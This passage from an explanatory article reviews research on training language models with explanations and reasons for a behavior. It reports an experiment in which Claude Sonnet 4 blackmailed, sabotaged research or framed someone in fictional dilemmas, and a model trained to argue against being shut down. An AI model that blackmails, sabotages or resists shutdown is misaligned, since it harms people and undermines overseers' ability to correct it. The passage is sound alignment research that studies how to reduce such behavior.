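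Carton and colleagues tried discarding the highlights that led the model to a wrong answer, but this did not improve accuracy. When they trained only on highlights from which BERT could predict the correct label, accuracy fell from 71.2 to 71.0 percent on reading comprehension, from 91.5 to 90.6 percent on fact checking, and from 90.1 to 88.8 percent on e-SNLI. The filter may have removed too much training data. Developers who filter explanations should therefore test the filter like any other change to the training method.

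### Scarce or confounded data

Explanations tend to help most when labels are scarce. On the movie reviews, the gain from highlights fell from 6.0 points with 600 reviews to 2.9 points with 1,200. Pruthi and colleagues also trained students on question-answering explanations from another model. The gain was 7.9 points with 250 questions and 2.9 points with 4,000, and it disappeared with 16,000. A developer who tests only one amount of data could conclude that explanations are very useful or useless, depending on the amount.

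Retrieved explanations made no significant difference even with only 5,000 examples of e-SNLI, less than 1 percent of the dataset, so a shortage of data isn't enough on its own to make explanations help.

Confounded data offer a better opportunity. In an Anthropic experiment similar to the toy-box example, researchers first trained two language models on documents explaining the values behind some cheese preferences. One model's documents attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other's to support for America. The researchers then trained both models on the same cheese preferences, which fitted both values. Each model generalized according to the value in its own documents.

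However, naming the real cause doesn't always resolve the confusion. In Hase and Bansal's number task, explanations that listed all four numbers gave over 99 percent accuracy when the two pairs of numbers were uncorrelated in training. They stopped working when both pairs always pointed to the same label, and accuracy was only about 75 percent. The model could then fit the training data without learning how the explanation identified the right pair.

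ReCouPLe likewise needed tasks in which the cue varied. In the cheese experiment, the models could already understand documents about affordability. Explanations of confounded data therefore seem to work best when the model has learned from other data what the explanations mean.

### Training on the reasons for a behavior

Two experiments from 2026 compare training language models on a behavior alone with training them on the behavior and the reasons for it. In both, models or researchers wrote the reasons, so neither experiment measures the value of annotators' explanations.

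In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model initially misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15 percent. The researchers then generated new responses using instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses showed the same good behavior but explained it more often, and training on them reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent.

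The researchers repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 examples in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But the responses may have differed in other ways, such as length or style. A control with equally long but irrelevant reasoning would help separate these effects.

They also trained Claude on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This dataset was much less like the test, yet it worked as well as a dilemma dataset 28 times as large. It also gave the best overall result in a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. The most important step was having Claude rewrite the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without it, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

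In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) controlled for the extra text. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to math questions in a box, then tested whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. In some runs, they also added a sentence to the start of every training answer.

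| Added sentence | Non-math answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

A neutral sentence that had nothing to do with boxes produced 52 points of the 84-point increase, and the researchers can't explain why. Without that comparison, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the stated rule. Other neutral sentences gave rates between 21.5 and 62.5 percent, so the content of the rule still mattered. The rule states a policy without justifying it, so this is a limited test of learning from reasons.

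Part of the effect may come from consistency, since a model that has just written that it boxes its answers is likely to do so. But the rule also worked when it appeared later in the response. The model boxed its answers just as often, 97.4 percent of the time, when training ignored the boxed answers.

In two further experiments, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a similar model to show concern for animals or to argue against being shut down. Training on responses that explicitly gave reasons for these attitudes had a stronger effect than training on versions that gave ordinary practical reasons instead. Both versions contained reasons, so the comparison shows only that the kind of reason matters.

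In the same experiments, reasons written by GPT-4.1 produced stronger attitudes than reasons the model had rewritten in its own words, but they also lowered the model's score more on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Testing only the target behavior would not detect this drop, so developers should also test unrelated abilities.

They should also check whether the improvement survives later training. De la Fuente and Conmy used unrelated, harmless examples to further train two models that Anthropic had trained to follow a set of principles. Only one of the models had first been trained on documents discussing those principles. At its worst point, the model without the documents lost 88 percent of its improvement in behavior, compared with 39 percent for the other. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.
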